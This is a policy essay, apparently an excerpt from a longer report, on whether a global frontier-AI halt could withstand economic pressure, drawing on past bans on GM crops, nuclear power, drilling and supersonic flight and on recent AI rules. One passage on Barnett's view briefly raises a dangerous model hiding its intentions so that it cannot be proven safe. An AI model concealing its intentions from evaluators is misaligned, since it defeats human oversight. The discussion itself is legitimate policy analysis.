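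Surveys give mixed evidence on whether older people are more hostile to AI in general. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. In the Annenberg survey, 47% of those under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The questions were different, but the contrast makes it hard to predict how support for a halt would change as voters aged.

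### Opinion in the fifteenth year

Opinions about AI can change considerably in much less than fifteen years. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and opposition to new data centres in their area rose by 12 points. Their average expectation of AI's effect on the country hardly changed, but the correlation between their first and second answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency, so some people probably became more positive and others more negative.

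People who answer a poll about a pause today have to imagine the pause, but they can see AI companies, new models and worried researchers in the news. Fifteen years into a real halt, voters would know what the halt was like and would have to imagine both the danger and the benefits of ending it.

Some of today's support for a halt comes from alarm at how fast AI is improving, and a successful halt would remove that concern. The wish for better AI might also fade as people got used to the models they had. It is hard to say which would fade faster, and a single event could revive either. Inspectors might catch a group secretly training a dangerous model, or a foreign clinic might offer a cure found with forbidden AI. News like that would probably change more minds than a slowly growing output gap.

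## How forgone gains affected earlier technology bans

No AI halt has lasted fifteen years, but several countries have banned other technologies for longer than that. Opponents of those bans argued, as opponents of a halt would, that people were giving up income, fuel or speed because of an exaggerated danger. Some of the bans ended and others are still in force. Looking only at those that ended would be misleading, because people complained about forgone gains under nearly all of the bans.

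A forgone gain might end a ban in at least three ways. The loss could accumulate until people refuse to bear it. A sudden rise in prices could make them notice the loss. Or a company could try to sell a product that the ban blocks, which would show people exactly what they are missing.

| Ban | In force | Gain forgone | Who wanted it to end | What happened before the decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
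| South Australia: genetically modified food crops | 2004–2020 | A$11–33 million in 15 years | Farm organisations, Liberal Party | New government ordered a review | Lifted except on Kangaroo Island |
| Sweden: new nuclear reactors | 1980–2010 | No agreed figure | Centre-right parties, power companies | Climate targets, later high power prices | Loosened in 2010 and again in 2023 |
| Belgium: nuclear power | 2003–2025 | No agreed figure | Centre-right parties, nuclear industry | Energy crisis, then a new government | Repealed |
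| United States: new offshore drilling | 1981–2008 | About 1.6% of US oil output | Oil industry, Republicans | Petrol above $4 a gallon | Lapsed |
| United States: supersonic flight over land | Since 1973 | Not measured | Boom Supersonic | A quiet test flight | Under revision since 2025 |
| New York: fracking for gas | Since 2008 | 23% of property value where drilling was likeliest | Landowners, gas companies | Gas prices fell | Became law in 2020 |
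| Germany: nuclear power | 2002 law, changed in 2010 and 2011 | €3–8 billion a year | Conservatives and liberals | Energy crisis | Completed in 2023 after a short delay |
| Tasmania: genetically modified crops | Since 2001 | A$4 million a year | Some crop growers | Scheduled review | Extended to 2029 |

Five of these eight bans have ended or loosened, but a different choice of bans would give a different proportion.

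### The size of the loss

In 2003 Australia's national regulator approved the country's first genetically modified (GM) canola, an oilseed crop altered to survive a common weedkiller. Most states then banned it. Because the national regulator was responsible for safety, the states could ban the crop only to protect their farmers' access to markets that might reject GM food. Victoria lifted its ban in 2008 and Western Australia in 2010, according to *Genetically modified crops*, a history from South Australia's agriculture department (PIRSA). New South Wales let its ban lapse in 2021, while the Australian Capital Territory still has one, according to the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Snapshot of genetically modified canola in Australia* (2025).

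South Australia kept its ban on GM crops until 2020. Labor governments renewed it three times. The Liberals then won the 2018 election with a promise to review it, and hired the economist Kym Anderson to do so. Anderson (2019), in *Independent Review of the South Australian GM Food Crop Moratorium*, estimated that GM canola would earn a farmer A$38 more per hectare than non-GM canola, after costs such as chemicals and seed fees. It sold for about 5% less but yielded 10% more. From per-hectare differences like this one and the area that farmers would probably have switched to GM canola, Anderson estimated the loss since 2004 at up to A$33 million. InDaily's *Moratorium on GM crops costs SA farmers millions, review finds* (2019) gives the range as A$11 million to A$33 million.

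Even the highest figure comes to only about A$230 a year for each of the state's 9,400 farms, or roughly 0.002% of the state's annual output in total. If bans ended only when losses became too large to bear, this one would not have ended.

Tasmania kept its ban despite larger estimated losses. In 2012, consultants hired by the state government estimated that the ban cost farmers a net A$4 million a year, according to Ivan Dean, a member of the upper house (Parliament of Tasmania, 2019). The Examiner's *Canola coming $9m cropper* gives different figures from the consultants' work that year: a loss of A$9 million a year for the canola industry, against A$1.9 million in premiums for GM-free canola. By either estimate, Tasmania lost more than South Australia, with less than a third as many people. Tasmania extended its ban by ten years in 2019, the year of Anderson's review.

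The two states differed in what farmers thought they gained from the ban. Tasmanian beef exporters told the government that GM-free status had helped them win customers in Japan and the United States. Beef was the state's most valuable food export, at A$210 million a year. One abattoir said its programme for GM-free, grass-fed and hormone-free beef paid farmers an extra A$125 an animal. Dean objected that the abattoir also bought cattle elsewhere in southern Australia, and that nobody had measured how much of the premium came from the ban. The objection is reasonable, but farmers were already receiving the A$125 and had never had the bigger harvests from GM crops. Tasmania's main farm association welcomed the extension of the ban, according to Grain Central's *Tasmania extends ban on GMOs* (2019). The government said its review had found that the benefits of keeping the ban still greatly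 outweighed those of ending it.

In South Australia, by contrast, organisations representing most of the farms asked for immediate repeal. Anderson found that the state's wheat, barley and canola fetched no more than the same crops from states that allowed GM. Buyers in the European Union took 72% of South Australia's canola exports, but they took almost as large a share of Western Australia's and New South Wales's. Kangaroo Island was the exception, because its growers could sell GM-free grain to Japan at high prices. The government kept the ban there, which Anderson estimated reduced the benefit of repeal by less than 2%.

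Repeal was still difficult. According to PIRSA, the upper house blocked it in 2019, first as a regulation and then as a bill. InDaily's *Councils to get say on GM crops after Govt backdown* (2020) reports that it passed in 2020 after the government accepted a Labor proposal the premier had once called "stupid". Local councils could apply to stay GM-free, and 11 of 68 did, but the minister refused them all. The National Farmers' Federation's *Bipartisanship on GM regulation opens new opportunities for South Australian farmers* welcomed a decision it said had been a long time coming.

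The ban's sixteen years mattered mostly because they gave South Australians time to watch neighbouring states grow GM canola. Farmers there had grown it for about a decade and kept it separate from other grain without trouble, and South Australians who had worried about losing their markets could see that their neighbours had not lost theirs. The accumulated loss mattered less. Anderson expected the ban to cost at least another A$5 million if it stayed until 2025, or about A$0.7 million a year, the same annual rate as the lowest estimate for the past. The gain from lifting it was therefore no larger than it had been at the start.

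In New York, the people affected lost much more. Fracking releases gas by pumping fluid into shale rock at high pressure, and part of New York lies over the same shale that made some Pennsylvania landowners rich. The state stopped approving large fracking wells in 2008, announced a ban in 2014 and wrote it into law in 2020. *Valuation of Expectations* (Andrew Boslett, Todd Guilfoos and Corey Lang, 2016) compared property values on both sides of the state border and found that the 2008 moratorium had cut them by 23% in the parts of New York where drilling was most likely.

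Landowners organised, and in 2015 officials from 15 towns near the border discussed joining Pennsylvania. But the landowners were a small minority. Most New Yorkers lived far from the shale and could burn Pennsylvania's gas, and a Quinnipiac poll taken days after the 2014 announcement found that 55% supported the ban and 25% opposed it. Olson's argument about small groups implies that the landowners should have had more success. One reason they didn't may be that their opponents were also highly motivated, because New York City gets much of its drinking water from the region and many residents feared contamination.

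### High energy prices

A price shock ended the US ban on new offshore drilling. From 1981 Congress used a clause in the annual budget to stop the government from leasing parts of the seabed to oil companies, first off California and later along most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts. In July 2008 oil reached $147 a barrel, and petrol cost more than $4 a gallon. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who put producing energy ahead of conserving it had risen from 35% to 47% since February. President George W. Bush lifted a separate presidential ban in July. In September, five weeks before an election, the Democrats who controlled Congress let the budget clause lapse.

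The US Energy Information Administration had estimated in 2007 that opening these waters to drilling would raise American oil production by about 1.6% between 2012 and 2030, with an insignificant effect on prices. By December 2008 the price of oil had fallen to around $40 a barrel anyway. The government held no lease sale off the Atlantic or Pacific coast in the next fifteen years.

So voters turned against the drilling ban because drilling sounded like a remedy for a problem they had, whether or not it was one. Opponents of an AI halt could similarly present frontier AI as the remedy for a recession or an epidemic, and few voters could judge whether new models would arrive in time to help.

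The drilling ban was also easier to end because it expired every year unless Congress renewed it. Unlike opponents of South Australia's ban, its opponents did not need to win a vote. The MIRI draft would be harder to end this way, since its limits would stay in place unless both the United States and China agreed to loosen them.

Belgium passed a law in 2003 to close all its reactors and forbid new ones. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Belgium faced the same energy crisis as Germany and postponed the end of nuclear power by ten years. The government kept the two newest reactors open after long negotiations with their operator, Engie, according to The Brussels Times' *House approves end to nuclear phase-out legislation*. In May 2025, under a new government, parliament repealed the phase-out by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions, according to *Belgian parliament scraps nuclear phaseout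 plan* (Inayatullah, 2025). Only the Greens voted against the repeal. According to S&P Global, the vote allowed new reactors and let the two newest existing ones run until 2045.

Germany had also passed a law in 2002 to close its reactors. Angela Merkel's government extended their lives in 2010, then reversed itself after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, closing eight reactors and setting a deadline of 2022 for the rest. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* that the closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because of deaths from the pollution of coal plants that replaced some of the reactors. When the energy crisis came, Chancellor Olaf Scholz let the last three reactors run three and a half months past the deadline. They closed in April 2023, although 59% of Germans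 polled for the broadcaster ARD that month said leaving nuclear power was wrong.

The Greens sat in both governments in 2022, so their presence alone doesn't explain the difference. Belgium had more to lose, because its reactors supplied about half of its electricity before the crisis, while Germany's last three supplied about 6%. The German operators had also spent a decade preparing to close and had already settled with the government over compensation, and by 2022 they were not pressing to stay open. Even in Belgium, the shock did not prevent every closure. According to World Nuclear News' *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear*, one reactor closed in September 2022 and another in January 2023, and two more were still due to close in late 2025, months after the repeal.

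In both countries the argument was mainly about existing power stations. Belgians stood to lose half their electricity, an adjustment loss, and their government avoided part of that loss. An AI halt of the kind MIRI proposes would leave existing models running and would have no comparable closing date. New York's fracking ban involved a forgone gain instead, and it survived a jump in gas prices in 2022.

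### New companies and products

The US ban on supersonic flight over land lasted half a century, then began to weaken within months of a test flight. An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, producing 1,253 booms, and by the end 27% of residents said they could not learn to live with the booms. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land.

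In January 2025 Boom Supersonic, founded in 2014 to build a supersonic airliner, flew a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. The flight relied on an effect physicists had long known about. Sound travels more slowly in the colder air higher up, so a shock wave from a high aircraft bends upwards as it descends into warmer air. If the aircraft flies only slightly faster than sound, the wave turns back before it reaches the ground. Boom says flying this way could take up to 90 minutes off a flight across the United States. In June President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to replace the speed limit with a noise standard.

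Concorde complicates this apparently good evidence that a new product can end a ban. British and French airlines flew it to the United States from 1976 to 2003, so Americans could see what the ban denied them on domestic routes, yet the ban stayed. Boom, by contrast, was an American company asking a sympathetic president, and its aircraft seemed to remove the reason for the ban. An AI company might likewise claim to have found a safe way to train more capable models. Boom could prove its claim with microphones, but nobody yet knows how to measure a superintelligence's safety in a comparable way.

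New products have also failed to end bans. In 2023 a company approached New York landowners about extracting gas with carbon dioxide instead of water, a method the state's fracking law did not cover. The state responded by widening the ban in 2024. In South Australia, Anderson calculated that a new canola rich in omega-3 oil might earn farmers an extra A$95 to A$134 a hectare, up to three and a half times the gain from the existing GM variety. The new canola gave the repeal campaign a better example, but farm groups already wanted the ban repealed.

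Tasmania allowed a form of gene editing while keeping its ban on genetic modification. SDN-1 is a gene-editing method that alters a plant's own DNA without adding any from elsewhere. Australia stopped regulating it as genetic modification in 2019, but Tasmania continued to do so. In April 2026 the Tasmanian Government (2026) allowed SDN-1, saying it had listened to industry. Dairy farmers wanted better grass and poppy growers wanted better yields. According to the *Tasmanian Gene Technology Policy* from NRE Tas, the state's environment department, officials reviewed the evidence in 2025, as the policy periodically requires, and found no reason to reconsider the ban early.

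### Fading fear and new governments

Sweden's nuclear reversal fits none of the three explanations well. In 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident in the United States, Swedes voted on nuclear power. Every option on the ballot included a phase-out (Pawlik and Zylka, 2026, *Swedish Nuclear Energy Renaissance*). Parliament let companies finish the reactors they were building and planned to close all the country's reactors by 2010, but by then Sweden had closed only the two at Barsebäck, in 1999 and 2005.

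Sweden had lost little electricity under its ban on new reactors. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden* says that closing Barsebäck removed 1,200 megawatts and that upgrades to the ten remaining reactors had added about 1,050 megawatts by the end of 2008. In February 2009 the governing centre-right parties agreed to end the phase-out. Bergenäs, in *Sweden reverses nuclear phase out*, argues that Sweden had never developed a credible long-term plan for the phase-out. In June 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to allow replacement reactors, according to The Energy Industry Times' *Sweden's nuclear ban overruled*. The environment minister, whose Centre Party had opposed nuclear power for decades, said Sweden needed it for carbon-free electricity.

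Fewer Swedes feared nuclear power by then. SlashGear's *Sweden Is Changing It's Mind About Nuclear Energy* cites University of Gothenburg surveys in which 75% of Swedes supported a phase-out in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster, and only 31% did around 2010. Sweden's own reactors had run for decades without a comparable accident, and people had also begun to worry about climate change. Support for a phase-out was back at 49% in 2020, so opinion had not settled.

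Power prices did matter to the second round of loosening. EurActiv's *Swedish government frees up legislation on nuclear expansion* (2023) mentions rising prices and climate targets as influences, along with a poll in which 59% of Swedes wanted to keep nuclear power and build more reactors if necessary. In November 2023 parliament removed the ten-reactor limit and the rule that confined reactors to existing sites.

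Neither vote brought much new electricity. Four reactors closed between 2016 and 2020, twice as many as had closed under the phase-out, because they were losing money, partly due to a special tax. In October 2026 Sweden had no reactor under construction, and the first firmly planned ones were not due until the mid-2030s. Investors feared another change of policy, and in June 2026 a government inquiry proposed giving them a right to compensation if politicians abandoned their unfinished reactors. AI companies might be similarly slow to return after a long halt if they thought the next government would reimpose it.

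Most of these reversals came under a new government. South Australia's followed the 2018 election, and Belgium's followed a change of coalition. The order on supersonic flight and the end of the federal limits on stem-cell research each followed a change of president. The exception is the offshore drilling ban, which ended because an election was approaching. A thirty-year halt would have to last through seven or eight US presidential elections.

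A change of government was not enough to end a ban that the new government's supporters liked. Tasmania's conservatives extended their ban, even though it cost more than the one their counterparts in South Australia repealed. Bans seem to have been most at risk when an organised group wanted them gone, the original fear had faded or looked mistaken, and a party friendly to that group had just taken power. A price shock or a new product could then affect when the ban ended. This explanation fits these cases partly because it was drawn from them, so it needs testing on others.

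### The worry that a pause would never end

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher (not the Barnett who wrote with Scher), worries that an AI pause could last too long. In a 2023 essay he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society will restrict advanced AI for more than ten extra years with no fixed date for lifting the restrictions. Some moratoria end quickly, such as the one biologists adopted in 1974 on combining DNA from different organisms. Others become indefinite bans, such as those on above-ground nuclear tests and human cloning. Barnett expects that an AI pause would tend towards an indefinite ban.

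One of his reasons is that the conditions for ending a pause might be impossible to meet. If companies had to prove a new model safe, they might fail for decades, because a dangerous model could hide its intentions. A compute overhang would also make restarting look more dangerous every year. And people who cared little about extinction, such as workers protecting their jobs, might come to support the pause. As an example of a temporary measure that became permanent, he cites Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium after Fukushima in 2011, which led to the country's final exit from nuclear power.

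The record supports Barnett's claim that governments easily extend bans. The US Congress renewed the drilling ban for more than 25 years, and New York's review of fracking turned into a prohibition. Germany is a slightly weaker example than he suggests, because the moratorium returned the country to a policy it had adopted in 2002 and dropped only a few months before the moratorium.

However, an extension does not bind later governments. In 2017 South Australia extended its ban to 2025, but the ban ended in 2020. It had lasted 16 years, compared with 22 for Belgium's, 27 for the drilling ban and 30 for Sweden's. Among the bans in the table, only the one on supersonic flight has clearly lasted longer than a halt would need to. Tasmania's and New York's may yet last that long. Denmark, which is not in the table, had banned nuclear power for 40 years when its parliament approved a study of the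 technology in 2025.

These durations suggest that one or two renewals are poor evidence that a ban will last thirty years. A government could extend an AI halt at year five and again at year ten, as Barnett fears, and still abandon it before any enhanced researchers had started work. The durations can't show how likely a halt is to end in its first ten years, because every ban in the table lasted at least a decade.

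Barnett also thinks an indefinite pause would be very hard to enforce. As chips and methods improved, training a dangerous model would become cheap, and any country that broke the rules could become enormously rich. He suspects that preventing violations for more than a few decades would take something like a global police state, which might remain after it was no longer needed. The bans in the table could be enforced without one, because nobody can hide a nuclear power station, and a farmer who grew forbidden canola would not have gained much.

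Yudkowsky and Soares also reject a permanent ban, but they set no end date and would allow development to restart only if people of much greater intelligence judged it safe. Those people might disagree with each other, or the public might not believe them. The halt could last indefinitely or collapse early, and measures against one outcome could make the other more likely. For example, the vetoes in the MIRI draft would help keep the halt in place through a bad year for the economy, but would also let a single government prolong it after alignment was solved.

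### Where the comparison with AI fails

The gains at stake in these bans were tiny compared with those that some economists expect from AI. The upper estimate for Germany's nuclear exit, €8 billion a year, is about a quarter of 1% of German GDP. If frontier AI added even 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, a halt would cost more than that by its third year, before subtracting the gains that existing models could still deliver. If it added one percentage point, the loss would pass that level within a few months and keep growing for decades. No democracy has kept a technology ban that cost nearly that much. New York's landowners came closest to losses of that size, but they were a small part of one state.

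The danger from AI is also much greater, at least in the view of those who want a halt. South Australians feared losing a premium on their grain, and opponents of supersonic flight wanted to avoid noise. People who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone should be willing to give up far more. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere addressed a more serious danger and has lasted, but its members gave up little because they could keep testing underground.

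Fear faded in South Australia and Sweden partly because people could watch the technology at work, either across a border or in the plants they already had. A worldwide AI halt would produce no such record, so a government would find it harder to show that the danger had been exaggerated, though there would also be little new evidence to frighten people.

Other countries and states went on using almost all of these technologies, so the loss was visible to producers under a ban. Landowners in New York could see their neighbours in Pennsylvania collecting royalties, and South Australian farmers could compare their yields with Victoria's. But consumers could still buy gas, electricity or cooking oil from elsewhere, so most of them lost very little and had no reason to push for repeal. Under a worldwide AI halt, producers would have no neighbours to compare themselves with, but consumers could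 not import better models, so the loss would fall on everyone.

Of the bans considered here, the ban on supersonic flight most resembles a worldwide halt, because people had little chance to see what they were missing. Many other countries had similar rules, and after Concorde retired in 2003 no airline anywhere offered supersonic travel. For the next two decades travellers had no faster flights to compare theirs with, and few complained. This ban also lasted the longest. But it is only one case, and saving a few hours on a flight matters much less than curing cancer.

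## Economic pressure on the AI restrictions already tried

Governments have already restricted AI, though far more mildly than a halt would. The United States limits the sale of advanced chips to China, the European Union regulates AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, and Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. Because these rules are so recent, they are better evidence about the first few years of a halt than about its twentieth. In those early years, AI companies would still be rich and would know exactly which rules were costing them money.

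| Restriction | Loss already suffered | Loss predicted | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US controls on AI chips for China | Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge in 2025 | Chinese chipmakers take over the market | Loosened in 2025 and January 2026, tightened in November |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Preparation costs only | Europe falls further behind the United States | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
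| Italy's block on ChatGPT | A few days of disruption | Italian companies fall behind | Lifted after four weeks |
| Slowdown that US laboratories allegedly agreed on | None shown | Subscriptions improve more slowly | Subscribers sued in September 2026 |

### Chip exports to China

The US government has barred Nvidia from selling its leading AI processors to China since 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits. One of these, the H20, brought in an estimated $12 billion to $15 billion in a year, Business Standard reports.

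In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia did not expect to get one. Nvidia told investors to expect a $5.5 billion charge, and its shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading, according to Fortune (2025). The actual charge, for unsold stock and purchase commitments, was $4.5 billion. Computer Weekly reports that Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Nvidia estimated that it would miss $8 billion in sales the next quarter, according to Techedt's *Nvidia braces for billions in losses over H20 chip export rules*.

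Nvidia's shares soon recovered, and in July 2025, with the H20 still banned, it became the first company worth $4 trillion. It kept lobbying against the ban, and later that month it said the government had promised to license the H20 again. In August the government agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. "Every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy," Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that month, according to Fortune (2025). But Chinese officials had begun to discourage companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia left it out of its sales forecast even though the ban had been lifted.

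Nvidia then won permission to sell a stronger chip, the H200. President Trump announced the change after meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, and in January 2026 the government began reviewing licence applications individually. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The government therefore had its own financial reason to allow the sales. The official in charge of export controls pressed staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports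 to China*.

The policy tightened again in November 2026 with new rules meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). A day later Kress, acting chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter but was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why. Betz (2026) adds in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia's forecast leaves out Chinese data-centre sales.

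Nvidia can now more easily afford to lose its licensed sales to China. Xinhua put Nvidia's revenue for the quarter at $115.8 billion, so those sales were about 2% of the total. Customers in China had provided 13% of revenue in the year to January 2025, according to Economic Ideal (2025). Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

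Supporters of the controls make two security arguments. Economic Ideal reports that US officials worry China could link H20s into supercomputers for military work such as simulating nuclear weapons. Other supporters want to deny Chinese laboratories computing power so that American ones keep their lead in AI. Huang replies that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", and that the controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor.

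Much of this dispute depends on how soon companies such as Huawei could replace Nvidia's chips. If they could do so quickly, the controls would cost the United States revenue and gain it little time. If they needed many years, each chip Nvidia sold would give China computing power it could not otherwise have had.

Nvidia's lobbying clearly mattered, but the licences were also part of a wider negotiation between Washington and Beijing, so it is hard to say how much lost revenue alone influenced them. Nvidia won exceptions to the controls, but even at their loosest, the controls kept its newest chips out of China.

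### The delay to the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, sets stricter rules for AI that could do more harm. It bans a few practices and heavily regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. For these systems, companies must manage the risks, check the quality of the data and keep a human in charge.

The economic case against such rules became much stronger two months later, when Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published *The Future of European Competitiveness* at the European Commission's request. Draghi found that the EU's GDP was about 15% below US GDP in 2002 and 30% below in 2023. He blamed the gap mainly on slow productivity growth, especially the EU's weakness in digital technology, and listed heavy regulation among the causes.

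Businesses soon used this argument against the AI Act. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to delay the Act's main duties by two years. The Commission said there would be no pause. In September Draghi called for a pause on the high-risk rules, and in November the Commission proposed a delay as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU technology law. More than 120 civil-society groups objected to the package.

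Parliament approved the changes in June 2026, saying they would support companies while keeping the Act's main provisions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). National governments gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Most of the high-risk duties were due in August 2026 but will now start 16 months later, on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products will start in August 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the duties did not change, and that a rule requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on time.

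Lawmakers tightened the Act in one respect. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that the omnibus expanded the restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated images of child abuse. Politicians who wanted to look friendly to business were evidently still willing to ban uses of AI that frightened or disgusted voters.

The competitiveness argument was weaker than its success suggests. Draghi's gap opened before the AI Act existed, so the Act cannot have caused it. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* that the Commission estimates the extra cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. At the upper figure, a company with a hundred such systems would pay about €4 million. That would be a nuisance for a large company and could be serious for a small one, but it is far too little to explain a 30% difference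 in GDP. The estimate leaves out products that companies might never launch because of the rules, and nobody has a good measure of those.

Lost competitiveness was one reason for the delay. Another was that the organisations that write Europe's technical standards were late, so companies would have had to comply with the law before they had detailed guidance. The Act's supporters disliked the reform. Raposo (2026), who thinks the high-risk rules are excessive, was also critical. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and holds that the EU mostly gained time.

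The EU's experience suggests a restriction is most vulnerable to economic pressure just before it takes effect. Companies had spent money preparing for the high-risk duties, but no one had yet benefited from them, and lawmakers could grant a delay without admitting the law was wrong. The MIRI draft allows 120 days for moving large chip clusters, which would leave opponents little time to campaign for a similar delay. Phasing in a halt over several years would give them much more time.

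### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The only direct measurement of what happened when people suddenly lost an AI tool comes from Italy. On 31 March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, arguing that the company had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. OpenAI then made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. Some Italian programmers complained that the block threatened to make the country's developers and businesses less competitive.

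Within three weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), two economists at Monash University, reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 1,800 Italian users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with 6,400 users in Austria and France.

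The 50% figure covers only "releases", finished versions of software that others can download, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day 2.4% of these users published a release, and the block lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. The three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organisation.

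A year later, the economists replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 GitHub users and added Spain to the comparison. They measured how much Italian users' activity changed between the four working days before the block and the four after it, then subtracted the change among users in the other countries.

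| Users | Recorded any output on an average day | Estimated effect of the block |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23.1% | +0.6 points, not significant |
| Less experienced (joined GitHub in 2017 or later) | 23.4% | +1.9 points, weakly significant |
| Experienced | 22.9% | −0.8 points, not significant |

Italy's block on ChatGPT had no clear effect on output overall. Less experienced programmers produced slightly more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners answers they could not tell were faulty, or that it had been distracting them. Italian users as a whole closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and requests), so the block did do some harm.

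Many Italians also got around the block. On the first working day, the share of Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 percentage points on Google's scale. Use of hidden entry points to the anonymity network Tor was about 9% higher over the week. Programmers could switch to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool the block did not cover.

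WashU Olin's *A cautionary tale* (2023) describes a separate study, which concluded that the block hurt Italian businesses. Jeremy Bertomeu, one of the study's researchers, complained that the regulator had acted without consulting the people affected or any elected official. But the block ended in late April because OpenAI responded to the regulator's privacy concerns, and there is little sign that economic losses forced the regulator to lift it.

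A similar block today would probably do much more harm, because AI models are far better at programming than they were in early 2023 and companies depend on them more. Unlike a block, a halt that left existing models running would not take away anyone's tools. People also could not use a VPN to reach a better model abroad, because no country in the agreement would have trained one.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

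AI companies and their investors tried to influence the US Congress in 2026 by giving to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. A widely quoted total of $250 million includes $170 million spent by cryptocurrency companies, according to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

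The AI money came mostly from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among its largest donors. The group said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

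Public First wants stronger safeguards. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action (WYSU, 2026). According to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, the two networks differ less than their rivalry suggests, because both accept some rules and they disagree mostly about whether federal law should replace state law. Neither network was campaigning for or against anything like a halt.

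The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who helped write the state's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts $21.3 million spent for or against him, over 40% of what the networks spent on all primaries. Public First, which supported Bores, spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In Utah that month, Republican Doug Fiefia won his state senate race after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

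The networks became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and observers told him that the companies had noticed how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future backed the Republican Darline Graham for a Senate seat in South Carolina, the closest race in which it spent heavily. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, while *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts it at nearly $4.1 million.

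These defeats do not prove that voters rejected the industry's views on AI law. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and most Republicans lost, regardless of which AI network had backed them. Public First spent $960,000 on a Republican in Alabama who won his primary and then lost. It also spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost. Both results could easily have happened without the money.

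Opponents of a halt would probably spend much more than $79 million, which is about 3% of what Nvidia earned from licensed Chinese sales in one quarter. The rules that the companies were fighting over in 2026 would have let them keep training new models, and the companies were divided. Anthropic has paid for the campaign for stronger safeguards, but a halt would end its main business too, and it might then side with OpenAI's investors.

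### Subscribers who sued over a slowdown

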